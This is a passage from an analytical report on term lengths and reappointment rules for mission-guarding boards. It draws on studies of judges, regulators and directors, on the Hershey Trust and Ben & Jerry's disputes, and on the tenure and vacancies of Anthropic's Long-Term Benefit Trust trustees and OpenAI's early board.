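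Alt and colleagues also compared states with a two-term limit to states with none. States whose second-term governors could not run again paid about 0.12 percentage points more to borrow than states whose second-term governors could. Their taxes were about 3 percent higher, though that estimate was less certain. Spending and growth did not clearly differ.

Second-term governors may have been more competent because they had learned the job or because voters had already rejected the weakest. The study could not separate these explanations. The difference matters for board design because a single six-year term allows as much learning as two three-year terms but includes no reappointment decision to screen out weak members. The study also counts low taxes and spending as good performance, which a voter who wanted better schools might dispute. Growth and borrowing costs are less disputable measures.

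State legislators also put in less effort in their last term. In 14 states with legislative term limits, members in their final permitted term missed nearly 13 percent of recorded votes, up from about 10 percent, and sponsored about 6 percent fewer bills. Their political positions showed no sign of becoming more extreme or more moderate. If guardians behave the same way, they will attend and prepare somewhat less in their last term, but their positions will not change.

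Company directors also respond to an approaching vote. Fos, Li and Tsoutsoura (2018), in *Do Director Elections Matter?*, collected election records for more than 30,000 directors between 2001 and 2010. The closer a board's directors were to their next election, the more the chief executive's job depended on the company's performance. Summarizing the research, Fos puts the difference at 15 percent for a one-standard-deviation change in the time to the next election. The result held when the researchers used only the timing of the directors' elections at other companies, which is unlikely to be connected with trouble at the company being studied.

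This is good evidence that reappointment can strengthen oversight, although the effect was absent where the chief executive chaired the board. The voters were also shareholders, who wanted failing chief executives removed. On a self-perpetuating board, the members themselves vote on reappointment, so a guardian close to a vote may decide it is safest to agree with the majority.

### Judges and regulators who want to stay

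The European Court of Human Rights has one judge from each member state, who also sits on cases brought against that state. Until 2010 judges served renewable six-year terms, so a judge who wanted another term needed the goodwill of a government that often appeared before the court. A reform then introduced a single nine-year term.

*Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) compares the separate opinions judges wrote before and after a reform that lengthened their terms and ended reappointment. After the reform, judges wrote more separate opinions, with more criticising the judge's own state and fewer defending it. They were also more likely to treat violations as systemic problems, and their votes became less favourable to their own states. The greater security of longer terms may explain part of the shift. Still, judges became more willing to criticise the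 body that had controlled their reappointment, and a mission-controlling board needs that willingness in its guardians.

A draft resolution before the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which elects the judges, warned that states might still have some leverage over them. One likely source of that leverage is a judge's next job, since a judge who finishes at 55 may hope for a post in their home country.

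Evidence from the Court of Justice of the European Union, where judges can serve again, is more favourable to reappointment. In *Shaping the Bench*, Hermansen and Naurin (2026) found that governments considered both a judge's ideology and influence on the court when deciding on reappointments. Where the court awarded important positions selectively and openly, influential judges were more likely to keep their seats. Governments seem to have relied partly on judges' opinions of their colleagues, which Hermansen and Naurin see as a challenge to the belief that renewable terms reduce independence.

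Peer judgment can therefore reward good work. But the fellow judges only supplied information, while peers on a self-perpetuating board decide on reappointment themselves. Governments also dropped judges over ideology, even though the court votes in secret. Secret ballots would probably protect a guardian even less, because the colleagues making the decision have heard the guardian argue.

American utility regulators face similar pressures. In *Oust the Louse*, Hauge, Jamison and Prieger (2011) followed members of state utility commissions from 1970 to 2005. Commissioners who allowed higher electricity prices were more likely to leave mid-term and less likely to serve again. Those not appointed by the current governor were also less likely to get another term. After a commission lost members in this way, prices were somewhat lower. Consumers may have gained, but a commissioner who thought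 the grid needed higher prices to stay reliable had reason to keep quiet.

Short terms can also make regulators timid when reappointment is not at stake. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, starts from the fact that a company will publicise a regulator's mistake if the decision was too tough, but not if it was too generous. Less able regulators who worry about their reputation therefore have a reason to be generous. This worry is stronger when the term is short, because the next job is closer.

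Leaver tested this on 99 electric utilities in 39 states between 1982 and 1990. The tough decision was to open a review of a utility's prices when its costs had fallen. Moving regulators from five-year to six-year terms was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the chance of a review in a given year, and about 12 points where costs had fallen furthest. Each extra year in a term was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for the average household. Leaver controlled for other differences between states and found no support for the rival theory that long terms help companies capture their regulators.

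A guardian is in much the same position as the officials in Leaver's study. Management will complain about a veto that turns out to be costly, but few people will notice when a guardian approves something it should have vetoed. Leaver's study tested the length of terms, not whether they were renewable, so it supports long terms more directly than nonrenewable ones.

### Central banks and a constitutional court

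Some public bodies combine long terms with a ban on reappointment. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14 years, members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight, and judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve 12.

The Federal Reserve says its governors' long, staggered terms are meant to help insulate it from day-to-day political pressure. One of the seven terms expires every two years, so a president who serves four years should fill only two seats. This depends on governors serving out their terms, and most do not. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) puts the median length of service since 1936 at 5.2 years and the mean at 6.8.

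The Bipartisan Policy Center gives several reasons why Federal Reserve governors often serve less than a full term. Most inherit the rest of someone else's term, many are academics who can take only two or three years' leave, and the chair and vice chairs serve four-year terms in those posts. Early departures have given presidents far more influence over the board than scheduled vacancies alone would. By the Congressional Research Service's count, Jimmy Carter appointed six new governors in four years instead of the scheduled two. Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush each appointed eight in eight years instead of four. In 2018, four of the seven seats were empty at once.

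The ban on reappointment also has gaps. A governor who fills an unexpired term may then seek a full one, which is how Alan Greenspan served more than 18 years. The chair's four-year term is renewable, so the most powerful governor still has a reason to please the president. A board could make the same mistake by giving its members a single long term but electing its chair every year.

The EU treaties guarantee the European Central Bank's independence from governments. National leaders choose its executive board, so limiting members to a single term also helps protect that independence. Some members have left early, including Jürgen Stark in 2011 and Sabine Lautenschläger in 2019, each with more than two years remaining.

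Before Germany's court adopted its present rule in 1970, some of its judges could seek re-election. The same reform allowed judges to publish dissents. The two changes are connected because a judge whose disagreements are public is easier to punish at reappointment. In a draft paper, Hermansen and Naurin describe the common view that, for this reason, combining renewable terms with public votes is incompatible with independence. German judges must also leave at 68, so someone who joins at 60 serves only eight years, though judges normally stay in office until a successor arrives.

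A long term protects its holder only if nobody can end it early. In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs to 2038, over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in June 2026 that she could stay while she contested the dismissal, according to Mueller's *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor* (2026). In a separate decision that day, it removed similar protection from the heads of other independent agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that presidents may now dismiss those officials at will. Their terms are the same length but no longer offer much security.

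The presidents of the Federal Reserve's 12 regional banks, by contrast, come up for reappointment every five years, and the governors in Washington could replace any of them. As of August 2025 they had never done so, according to Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?*. Either the presidents had all done well enough, or those who might have lost the vote adjusted or left beforehand, or the governors found it too unpleasant to refuse a colleague. The same three explanations could apply to a self-perpetuating board that has always renewed its members.

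### Choosing for a self-perpetuating board

None of these studies examined a board that chooses its own members. The strongest evidence for reappointment comes from governors and company directors, who depended on outsiders who wanted results, while the strongest evidence against it comes from judges, who had to please a party they were supposed to judge. A guardian who needs the votes of colleagues close to management is more like the judges, so a single long term looks better in that case. A board has more reason to keep reappointment if an outside elector that cares about the mission chooses its members.

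A single term needs two supporting rules. First, colleagues should be able to remove a member only for stated causes, or they could get rid of a critic at any time. Those causes should include neglect, such as missing a third of meetings in a year, since the board cannot drop an idle member by declining to renew the term. Second, the term should be long enough for a newcomer to learn the work and then apply what they have learned, so a single three-year term is a poor choice.

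A board could instead start each member with a one-year trial, followed by a single six-year term. Colleagues could vote out a member who plainly did not do the work during the trial, and members would have to worry about that vote for only one year in seven. But colleagues might also use the trial to screen out independent-minded members before they had a chance to be useful.

Boards that prefer two ordinary terms can make the renewal vote harder to use against a critic by keeping a member unless two-thirds of the other members vote against renewal. On a nine-seat board, eight colleagues vote. If renewal needs a majority, the member must keep the support of five. Under the two-thirds rule, six must vote to refuse, so three supporters are enough to keep the seat. An inactive member whom nobody supports would still lose the seat.

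## What happened when trusts and boards guarding a company's mission were given term limits?

Term limits removed long-serving board members in both of the best-documented cases. In 2016 Pennsylvania's attorney general pressed the Hershey Trust to accept a ten-year limit after complaints about spending and self-dealing, and the trust's board continued to choose its own members. In 2025 the new owner of Ben & Jerry's imposed a nine-year limit on an independent board that was suing the previous owner, Unilever, and the company later announced new directors itself. The Ben & Jerry's limit looks more like a way to remove critics than a governance reform, though no court has ruled on this. In Europe, foundations that own companies can replace the companies' directors without waiting for a term limit, as Novo Nordisk's foundation did in 2025.

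### The Hershey Trust promised the same limit twice

The Hershey Trust, which Milton Hershey set up in the early 1900s, supports a school for disadvantaged children. By 2016 it owned 30 percent of the chocolate company and controlled 81 percent of the votes, according to *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption* (DuVall, 2016). The board chose its own members, and its only outside overseer was the state attorney general.

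Fortune (2016) reported allegations of wasteful spending, self-dealing and disregard for term limits at the Hershey trust. The trust had paid a New York law firm $650,000 to find out whether one trustee, Robert Cavanaugh, had broken its conflict-of-interest rules. The firm cleared him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Kathleen Kane strikes latest deal to reform the Hershey School* (2016). In July 2016 a board member resigned, the fourth in a year, weeks after the chocolate company had rejected a $23 billion takeover offer from Mondelez (FoodIngredientsFirst, 2016). The attorney general's office threatened to go to court to remove trustees unless they settled by the end of the month.

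Under the agreement between the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General and the trustees of the Hershey School, board members serve for at most ten years, though the board can add one more year for continuity or in exceptional circumstances, according to the official summary that FOX43 (2016) published. Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* reports that each term lasts one year, that members cannot be re-elected in or after the year they turn 75, and that the board was to try to grow from ten members to 13. The agreement also capped directors' pay from the trust company at $110,000 a year, adjusted for inflation.

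The limit applied to sitting trustees, and five of the ten had to leave. A Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News listed the year each had joined.

| Trustee | Joined | Had to leave by the end of | Approximate service by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Senser | 2001 | 2016 | 15 years |
| Robert Cavanaugh | 2001 | 2016 | 15 years |
| James Nevels | 2007 | 2016 | 9 years |
| Velma Redmond (chair) | 2003 | 2017 | 14 years |
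| James Mead | 2007 | 2017 | 10 years |

A strict ten-year cap would have removed Senser, Cavanaugh and Redmond immediately and let Nevels stay until 2017. Instead, Nevels left early and Redmond stayed, because Attorney General Kathleen Kane thought the board needed continuity with so many others leaving. Negotiation as well as the rule therefore determined who left. Cavanaugh, Nevels and Mead were the trust's three representatives on the chocolate company's board, so the trust was losing the members who probably knew the company best.

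The trust had announced the same ten-year limit in 1994, as two five-year terms, to settle an earlier investigation. Senser and Cavanaugh joined after that announcement and still served for 15 years. Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* describes a later agreement with Kane that cleared the trustees of breaching their duties but required other changes in how they worked. Neither the limit nor the agreement made long-serving members leave on time, most likely because the people who had to enforce the limit were the people it would have removed, or their colleagues.

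The 2016 agreement, which is on file with the county court, added an outside check on appointments by requiring the board to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before it appoints anyone. But getting members to leave after ten years still depends mainly on the board, unless an attorney general is willing to take up the matter again.

The board hired a search firm to help fill nine seats: five from the required departures, one from a resignation and three from the expansion. Filling nine of 13 seats is a lot of change for a board that controls a large company, but Redmond and Mead could stay until the end of 2017, so the first newcomers had up to a year to serve with them.

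It is hard to tell whether the new trustees have done better. In 2021 one member went to court for financial records that he said the school had refused him, so the reform did not end disputes about openness. In December 2024 the trust turned down another approach from Mondelez, reportedly because the price was too low. Replacing most of the trustees evidently did not make the trust eager to sell, but a refusal over price is little evidence of how the new trustees weigh the school's interests against a good offer.

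### How Ben & Jerry's lost its independent directors

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would keep primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity. Unilever controlled most other parts of the business, so this board had much less power than the Hershey trustees.

Ben & Jerry's merger agreement with Unilever gave the board's independent members, called Class I directors, one-year terms and the right to name candidates for their own seats. Unilever, as the sole shareholder, had to elect those candidates and could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked for this in writing. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which the directors filed jointly with the foundation, describes these terms. It quotes Unilever's chief counsel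 at the time of the deal, who said of the board's permanence, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

Relations between the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever broke down in 2021, when the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the local rights without the board's consent, and the directors sued and then settled. They sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and, later, about Donald Trump. In their brief, they allege that Peter ter Kulve, then head of Unilever's ice cream business, told the Ben & Jerry's chief executive that year to "fix your board" or lose his job. Ter Kulve now runs The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over Ben & Jerry's when it separated from Unilever on 6 December 2025.

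The new rules followed within days, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Support* (2026), an earlier brief from the same side.

| Date in December 2025 | Event, as the directors describe it |
|---|---|
| 11 | The directors tell Magnum they have named Chris Miller, a former head of the social mission, to the board |
| 12 | Ter Kulve welcomes Miller by email; Magnum adopts new eligibility rules late the same day |
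| 14 | Magnum adds the rules to the articles of incorporation |
| 15 | Magnum removes the chair, Anuradha Mittal, at once; it tells Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson to leave by 31 December; it rejects Miller |

The rules counted years already served and barred anyone with more than nine from re-election in 2026. Mittal had been on the board since 2007 and its chair since 2018, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Magnum had also declared her unfit to serve, so the term limit was only one of its grounds for removing her. The other three independent directors faced a demand to comply with Magnum's code of conduct, and by 23 January 2026 they had also left. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that two of eight members remained, both with links to Magnum and Unilever.

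Under another amendment, a valid meeting would normally need at least one Class I director, but if none was eligible, the parent's representatives could meet alone. The company would have had little use for this exception if it expected the independent directors to fill their own vacancies promptly.

### The case for reform and the case for removal

In its announcement, the company presented the limit as aligning Ben & Jerry's with its new parent's governance model and with best practice. Moneywise traced the nine-year figure to the UK Corporate Governance Code. On its own, the rule is unremarkable. Mittal had served for 18 years, twice the British threshold, on a board that chose its own members. Advocates of term limits expect trouble in that situation.

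Magnum later made more serious accusations against Mittal in counterclaims filed on 4 September 2026. It called her abusive and discriminatory and said she had put friends on the board ahead of independent candidates. It also said she had channelled about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyer replied that Unilever executives had previously dismissed the allegations as "extreme personal slander". If Magnum can prove them, the allegations would justify acting against her, but they would not explain why two other directors had to leave for having served too long.

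Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School offer an argument that does not depend on misconduct. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports their view that the directors could impose almost any cost on Unilever and would be hard to remove, and that the directors' West Bank decision defeated its own purpose. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell in the West Bank. This is a good argument for some outside check on guardians, but a term limit is a poor check. Under a nine-year limit in force since 2000, Mittal would have left in 2016, before she became chair. Her colleagues would still have chosen her successor, and might well have chosen someone with the same views.

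The directors' strongest legal argument is that Magnum's term limit amounts to a removal the contract forbids. The merger agreement bars Unilever and its successors from removing Class I directors on their own initiative, and it contains no term limit for them. If the parent can declare a director ineligible whenever it likes, the bar on removal means very little. The directors cite an 1879 New York case holding that a company could not change its bylaws to take away a right it had granted by contract. Magnum answers that it amended the bylaws lawfully, that the changes codified existing requirements, and that the directors gave up their right to object by accepting earlier bylaws in 2022. The directors reply that the 2022 bylaws contained no term limit.

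The directors claim in their brief that most of the independent directors whom Magnum removed had served less than nine years. The public record better supports half, since Ben & Jerry's counted three people as ineligible and six independent directors left. Including Miller, who never took his seat, would make it four of the seven. But even if the figure is half, the term limit cannot explain all the departures.

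The other limits Magnum could have set are the best evidence of its purpose. A limit that counted only service after December 2025 would have removed nobody until December 2034. India's ten-year rule similarly ignored service before 2014. A limit that counted past service could have spread departures over two years, as Hershey's did, and let the remaining independent directors name replacements. Either would have brought turnover, but Magnum chose the version that took effect fastest, while the directors were suing its former parent, and applied it alongside a code of conduct that removed the rest. The British code that Moneywise cites is also milder, because it lets companies keep a director longer if they explain why.

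Magnum's demands on the charitable foundation also suggest that term limits were a way to remove people. According to the directors' January brief, Magnum told the foundation that continued funding would require term limits for trustees, counting past service, and a ban on trustees criticising Magnum. A company worried only about stale leadership would have no reason to ask for the ban. This account comes from Magnum's opponents and has not yet been tested at trial. But the dates, the counting of past service and the number of departures do not depend on their word alone, and together they make removal a more convincing explanation than concern about stale leadership.

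### What the court has decided so far

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that neither the Class I directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, including over the appointment and removal of directors. But he said the directors could challenge the new eligibility requirements, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The dispute over the term limit therefore continued, along with claims about missed payments. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant. Mittal has a separate defamation suit in San Francisco, which both companies want the court to dismiss.

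The ruling shows a gap in the 2000 agreement. Unilever had promised in writing not to remove the directors, but the right to enforce that promise belonged largely to Ben & Jerry's, which the directors' opponent owned. Any board of guardians is much safer when its members have their own right to enforce the rules that protect their seats, and the money to do so.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Their experience covers environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Co-founder Ben Cohen argues that the company added them improperly. A company spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The company also plans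 to replace the foundation.

These backgrounds do not suggest that Magnum has filled the board with people indifferent to the mission. But the new directors know how their predecessors left. The test of their independence will be whether they publicly oppose Magnum on an issue important to the company and keep their seats.

### Foundations that own companies

In northern Europe, a foundation with most of the votes in a company can change the company's board whenever it chooses. Foundations tend to use this power sparingly. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that Danish foundations were more stable owners than others, and that the companies they owned replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies.

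These findings suggest that a mission-controlling board can provide continuity without harming the business. They do not show that low turnover helped, because founders may be more inclined to leave a company to a foundation when the company is already strong. The study also measured turnover among managers, not foundation trustees.

At Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, this stability ended quickly in 2025. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77 percent of the votes. The company's share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak, and the foundation thought the board had been slow to respond to changes in the American market. The board wanted to add some new members and keep others for continuity, but the foundation wanted broader change. In October seven directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, announced that they would leave. Shareholders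 elected new directors in November, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016, became the company's chair.

Term limits played no part in this. Novo Nordisk's directors already faced election every year, and the foundation did not wait for the next regular vote. The foundation also gave a reason that outsiders could judge, since investors can see whether sales and the share price recover, while a dispute about a social mission has no such measure.

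Having Sørensen chair both boards still carries a risk. It leaves Novo Nordisk and its foundation with less of the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen linked to better performance, and it requires him to judge a business whose older strategy was partly his own. The foundation's trustees can hold the company's directors to account but are themselves accountable mostly to one another.

### Who wrote the rule, and who filled the seats

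| | Hershey Trust, 2016 | Ben & Jerry's, 2025 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who forced the change | The state attorney general, by agreement with the trust | The parent company | The controlling foundation |
| Limit | Ten years, with one possible extra year | Nine years | None |
| Did it apply to sitting members? | Yes, with departures over about 17 months | Yes, within days or weeks | Seven directors left after a dispute |
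| Who chose the replacements | The trust's board, after notice to the attorney general | The company, according to its critics in breach of contract | The foundation, through its votes |

Whether a term limit on sitting members is suspect depends on what the party that wrote it stood to gain. Hershey's rule counted past service because it would otherwise have left in place the trustees who had ignored the 1994 promise. It came from Pennsylvania's attorney general, who gained no seats when they left and was not a party they were supposed to restrain. The Ben & Jerry's directors, however, were supposed to restrain Magnum, and Magnum's rule gave it a board without any of them.

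The power to fill the seats matters at least as much as the term limit. If Magnum had imposed the same nine-year rule but let the three directors below the limit stay and name successors, the independent board would have survived, with Magnum's critics still in the majority. At Hershey, by contrast, the old trustees helped choose the new ones, so the limit changed the people more reliably than it changed the board's outlook.

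The founders of Ben & Jerry's could have prevented part of the dispute by putting a term limit in the 2000 agreement, with staggered departures and a ban on changing the eligibility rules without the independent directors' consent. Leaving it out protected long-serving directors for 25 years, but it also let their opponent introduce a reasonable-sounding reform whenever it chose.

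## What terms do the guardians at AI developers serve, and how long have they stayed?

Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) serve one-year terms, which their fellow trustees can renew without limit. The five who have left served an average of 15 months, and all five seats have been filled for only three of the trust's 39 months. OpenAI's nonprofit also began with annual elections. Five of its six directors lost their seats within a week in November 2023, although one later returned. None of these departures was due to a term limit.

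Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also develop large AI models, but none has a separate body that elects directors for the sake of a mission.

### The rule at Anthropic

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search and announced them in September 2023. Anthropic said they would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, write that they kept the terms short so that the trustees' peers would re-evaluate them often. The trustees must also consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. If a renewal counts as an appointment, this consultation covers every trustee every year.

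The rule seems to have survived Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, reports that the final prospectus sets renewable one-year terms with no term limit. The sitting trustees make appointments by majority vote after giving notice to the nominating committee of Anthropic's board.

That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust has power over the board. The trust's control therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that receives notice of new trustees. This notice gives management time to object, but not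 a veto.

For most of the trust's life, outsiders had to rely on summaries of these rules. On 7 October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the user loops (2026), called on the company to publish the trust agreement. Two weeks later, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's provisions as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement with its registration statement on 26 October, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). The agreement's details matter more than the stated one-year term, because that term does little to limit tenure if a trustee whose year has ended stays until someone calls a vote.

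According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the agreement in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. That is more enforcement than most self-perpetuating boards face. But the people who can sue are the company and its investors, whose interests the trustees are supposed to balance against everyone else's.

Stockholders may also be able to change the rule. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of them could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the size required would rise as the trust gained power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that power extends to the trustees' terms, the founders and employees, whom the trustees are meant to check, could shorten the trustees' service, much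 as Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's.

### Nine trustees in 39 months

Nine people have served on the trust. The table counts months from the announcement in September 2023 to December 2026.

| Trustee | Main affiliation when appointed | Joined | Left | Months served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving | 39 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 |
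| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | 7 |
| Jason Matheny | RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 | 3 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | 18 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 |
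| Ben Bernanke | Brookings Institution | July 2026 | Still serving | 5 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard University | October 2026 | Still serving | 2 |

The four current trustees have served an average of 16 months, but Shah accounts for more than half of their combined tenure. The other three average about eight months.

The 15-month average for departed trustees understates how long trustees tend to serve, because it leaves out Shah, who has stayed longest. A fairer measure divides the total months served by all trustees, past and present (137), by the number of departures (five), which gives one departure for about every 27 months of service. That is still shorter than an ordinary three-year term on an American nonprofit board.

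The absence of a term limit has therefore made no difference so far. The trust has lost five trustees in 39 months, whereas it would have lost about 2.7 if five trustees with staggered terms had each served six years and then left. Even a six-year limit counted from the first day would not require Shah, the longest-serving trustee, to leave until September 2029.

Most of the early departures were due to other work. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, Christiano left to run AI safety at a US government institute, and Cuéllar joined Anthropic. All nine trustees had careers elsewhere when they joined, so some turnover of this kind was likely under any rule on terms.

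It is less clear why Bahl and Robinson left. When the trust appointed Cuéllar, Anthropic announced that they had "concluded their terms", which could mean that they chose not to continue or that their colleagues did not reappoint them. The timing doesn't show which. One-year terms that began in September 2023 would have ended each September, so either the terms ran on a different calendar or both trustees left partway through a term.

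The trust's lawyers justified one-year terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another. Shah, Bahl, Robinson and Fontaine all stayed for more than a year, so each presumably passed at least one review. The trustees are not publicly known to have ever refused to renew a colleague. That could mean all four deserved to stay, or that the annual vote is a formality.

The departures of January 2026 took two of the trust's three most experienced members, cut the trustees' average tenure from about 23 months to 12, and left Shah as the only founding trustee. The timing was awkward because in February, by Zinner's account, the trust acquired the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, which gave it control of the board.

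### Seats that stayed empty

The trust has been slow to replace people. The table below assumes that each new trustee filled the seat that had been empty longest.

| Who left the seat | Vacant from | Who filled it | Months vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | December 2023 | Fontaine, June 2025 | 18 |
| Christiano | April 2024 | Cuéllar, January 2026 | 21 |
| Bahl | January 2026 | Bernanke, July 2026 | 6 |
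| Robinson | January 2026 | Stubbs, October 2026 | 9 |
| Cuéllar | August 2026 | Nobody by late November 2026 | 4 so far |

These vacancies total 58 of a possible 195 seat-months, or 30 percent. The total does not depend on who took which seat, but it would be higher if Bahl or Robinson stopped serving before the January announcement.

The trust may be filling seats faster. The last two seats it filled had been empty for six and nine months, compared with 18 and 21 months for the first two. The trust has reason to search carefully, because trustees cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, which rules out many people who know the company well. The original search for five trustees took a year. Even so, a fifth trustee would have been useful long before 2026.

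Vacancies give each remaining trustee more power. The trust has had only three members for 22 of its 39 months. If a majority of sitting trustees can appoint someone, two people could have decided every appointment in those months, and might also have decided whether the third trustee stayed.

Shah has served on the trust since it began, so he has probably voted on every trustee it has elected. If he left in 2027, none of the remaining trustees would have served during the trust's first 20 months, when the trustees were learning how to use their powers and elected their first director.

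### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee in January 2026. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations.

Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Bernanke joined, so they do not gain directly when the company becomes more valuable. But a trustee who hopes for a job at the company could lose that chance by annoying its managers, and neither a ban on shareholding nor a term limit addresses this problem.

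There is no public evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic, but during his seven months the trust gained its board majority and Bernanke was appointed. Discussions about the job must have begun before Cuéllar resigned. It is unclear from the announcement when they took place or whether he recused himself from the trust's decisions in the meantime.

The Danish cooling-off period covers executives who become guardians. Cuéllar moved in the opposite direction, and the company announced no gap between his roles. A waiting period for departing trustees would discourage such moves, but it might also deter candidates who expect to return to the industry.

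The company may benefit from having an executive who knows what worries the trustees, but the trust lost a member. That left it with three, and it had to start another search while the seat that Stubbs would take was still empty. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Stubbs filled one of two open seats in October and that Cuéllar had vacated the other.

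Similarly, Fidji Simo joined OpenAI's board in March 2024 and became its chief executive of applications in 2025. At both companies, management hired someone who had recently been responsible for overseeing it.

### How long Anthropic's directors serve

Anthropic's trustees elect directors but do not run the company, so the directors' terms determine how quickly a change in the trustees' views affects the board.

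According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote for the remaining directors. Once most of the founders have left and that share no longer exists, Anthropic plans to have staggered three-year terms for the board, with two or three of its seven seats up for election each year.

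Staggered terms make a company harder to take over, because a buyer normally has to win two annual elections to gain a majority. Most large American companies now elect all their directors every year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic is planning for a time after its founders have left, when it would still like to resist outside pressure.

The staggered board could also constrain the trust, because removing a director from such a board normally requires cause. If Anthropic's charter lets the trust remove the directors it elects without cause, the three-year terms will hardly restrict it. If not, trustees with one-year terms will be choosing directors they cannot replace for three years. If trustees keep leaving at the rate they have so far, most will be gone before a director they elected finishes one term.

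Those terms would begin just as the trust became most important. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, and describes it as suited more to good governance than to AI safety. How well it does either will depend partly on whether any trustee has by then served more than a year or two.

Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had elected, stepped down from the company's board in May 2026 after two years. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, so it had elected only three of the six directors in office, although it was entitled to fill four of the seven seats.

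Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. So a vacancy left the trust without its intended voting advantage for at least five months. A deadline for filling seats might have prevented this, but a rule on term lengths would not have.

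### OpenAI's original rule

The earliest detailed statement of OpenAI's rule on directors' terms is in its filings with California's charity regulator. Under the bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the nonprofit's directors were also its only members, and the members elected the directors every year. The clause on terms set no limit on re-election. Under the usual holdover rule, directors stayed in office until their successors were elected.

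The members could also remove any director at any time, with or without cause. This made the length of the term much less important, because a director could lose the seat whenever most of their colleagues wanted them out. OpenAI's directors had short terms and no protection from early removal, unlike the German judges and American central bankers discussed earlier, whose long terms are hard for others to cut short.

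OpenAI must have since amended at least the clause on board size, because the 2017 bylaws allowed between one and seven directors and the board had nine by early 2023. Only the members could amend the bylaws, so the directors could have repealed any term limit they adopted.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power over the company's board, but that power does not determine how long the foundation's own directors serve. OpenAI may have replaced its 2017 rule of annual terms, so it is safer to treat that rule as a record of the nonprofit's early terms than of its current ones.

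### The turnover of November 2023

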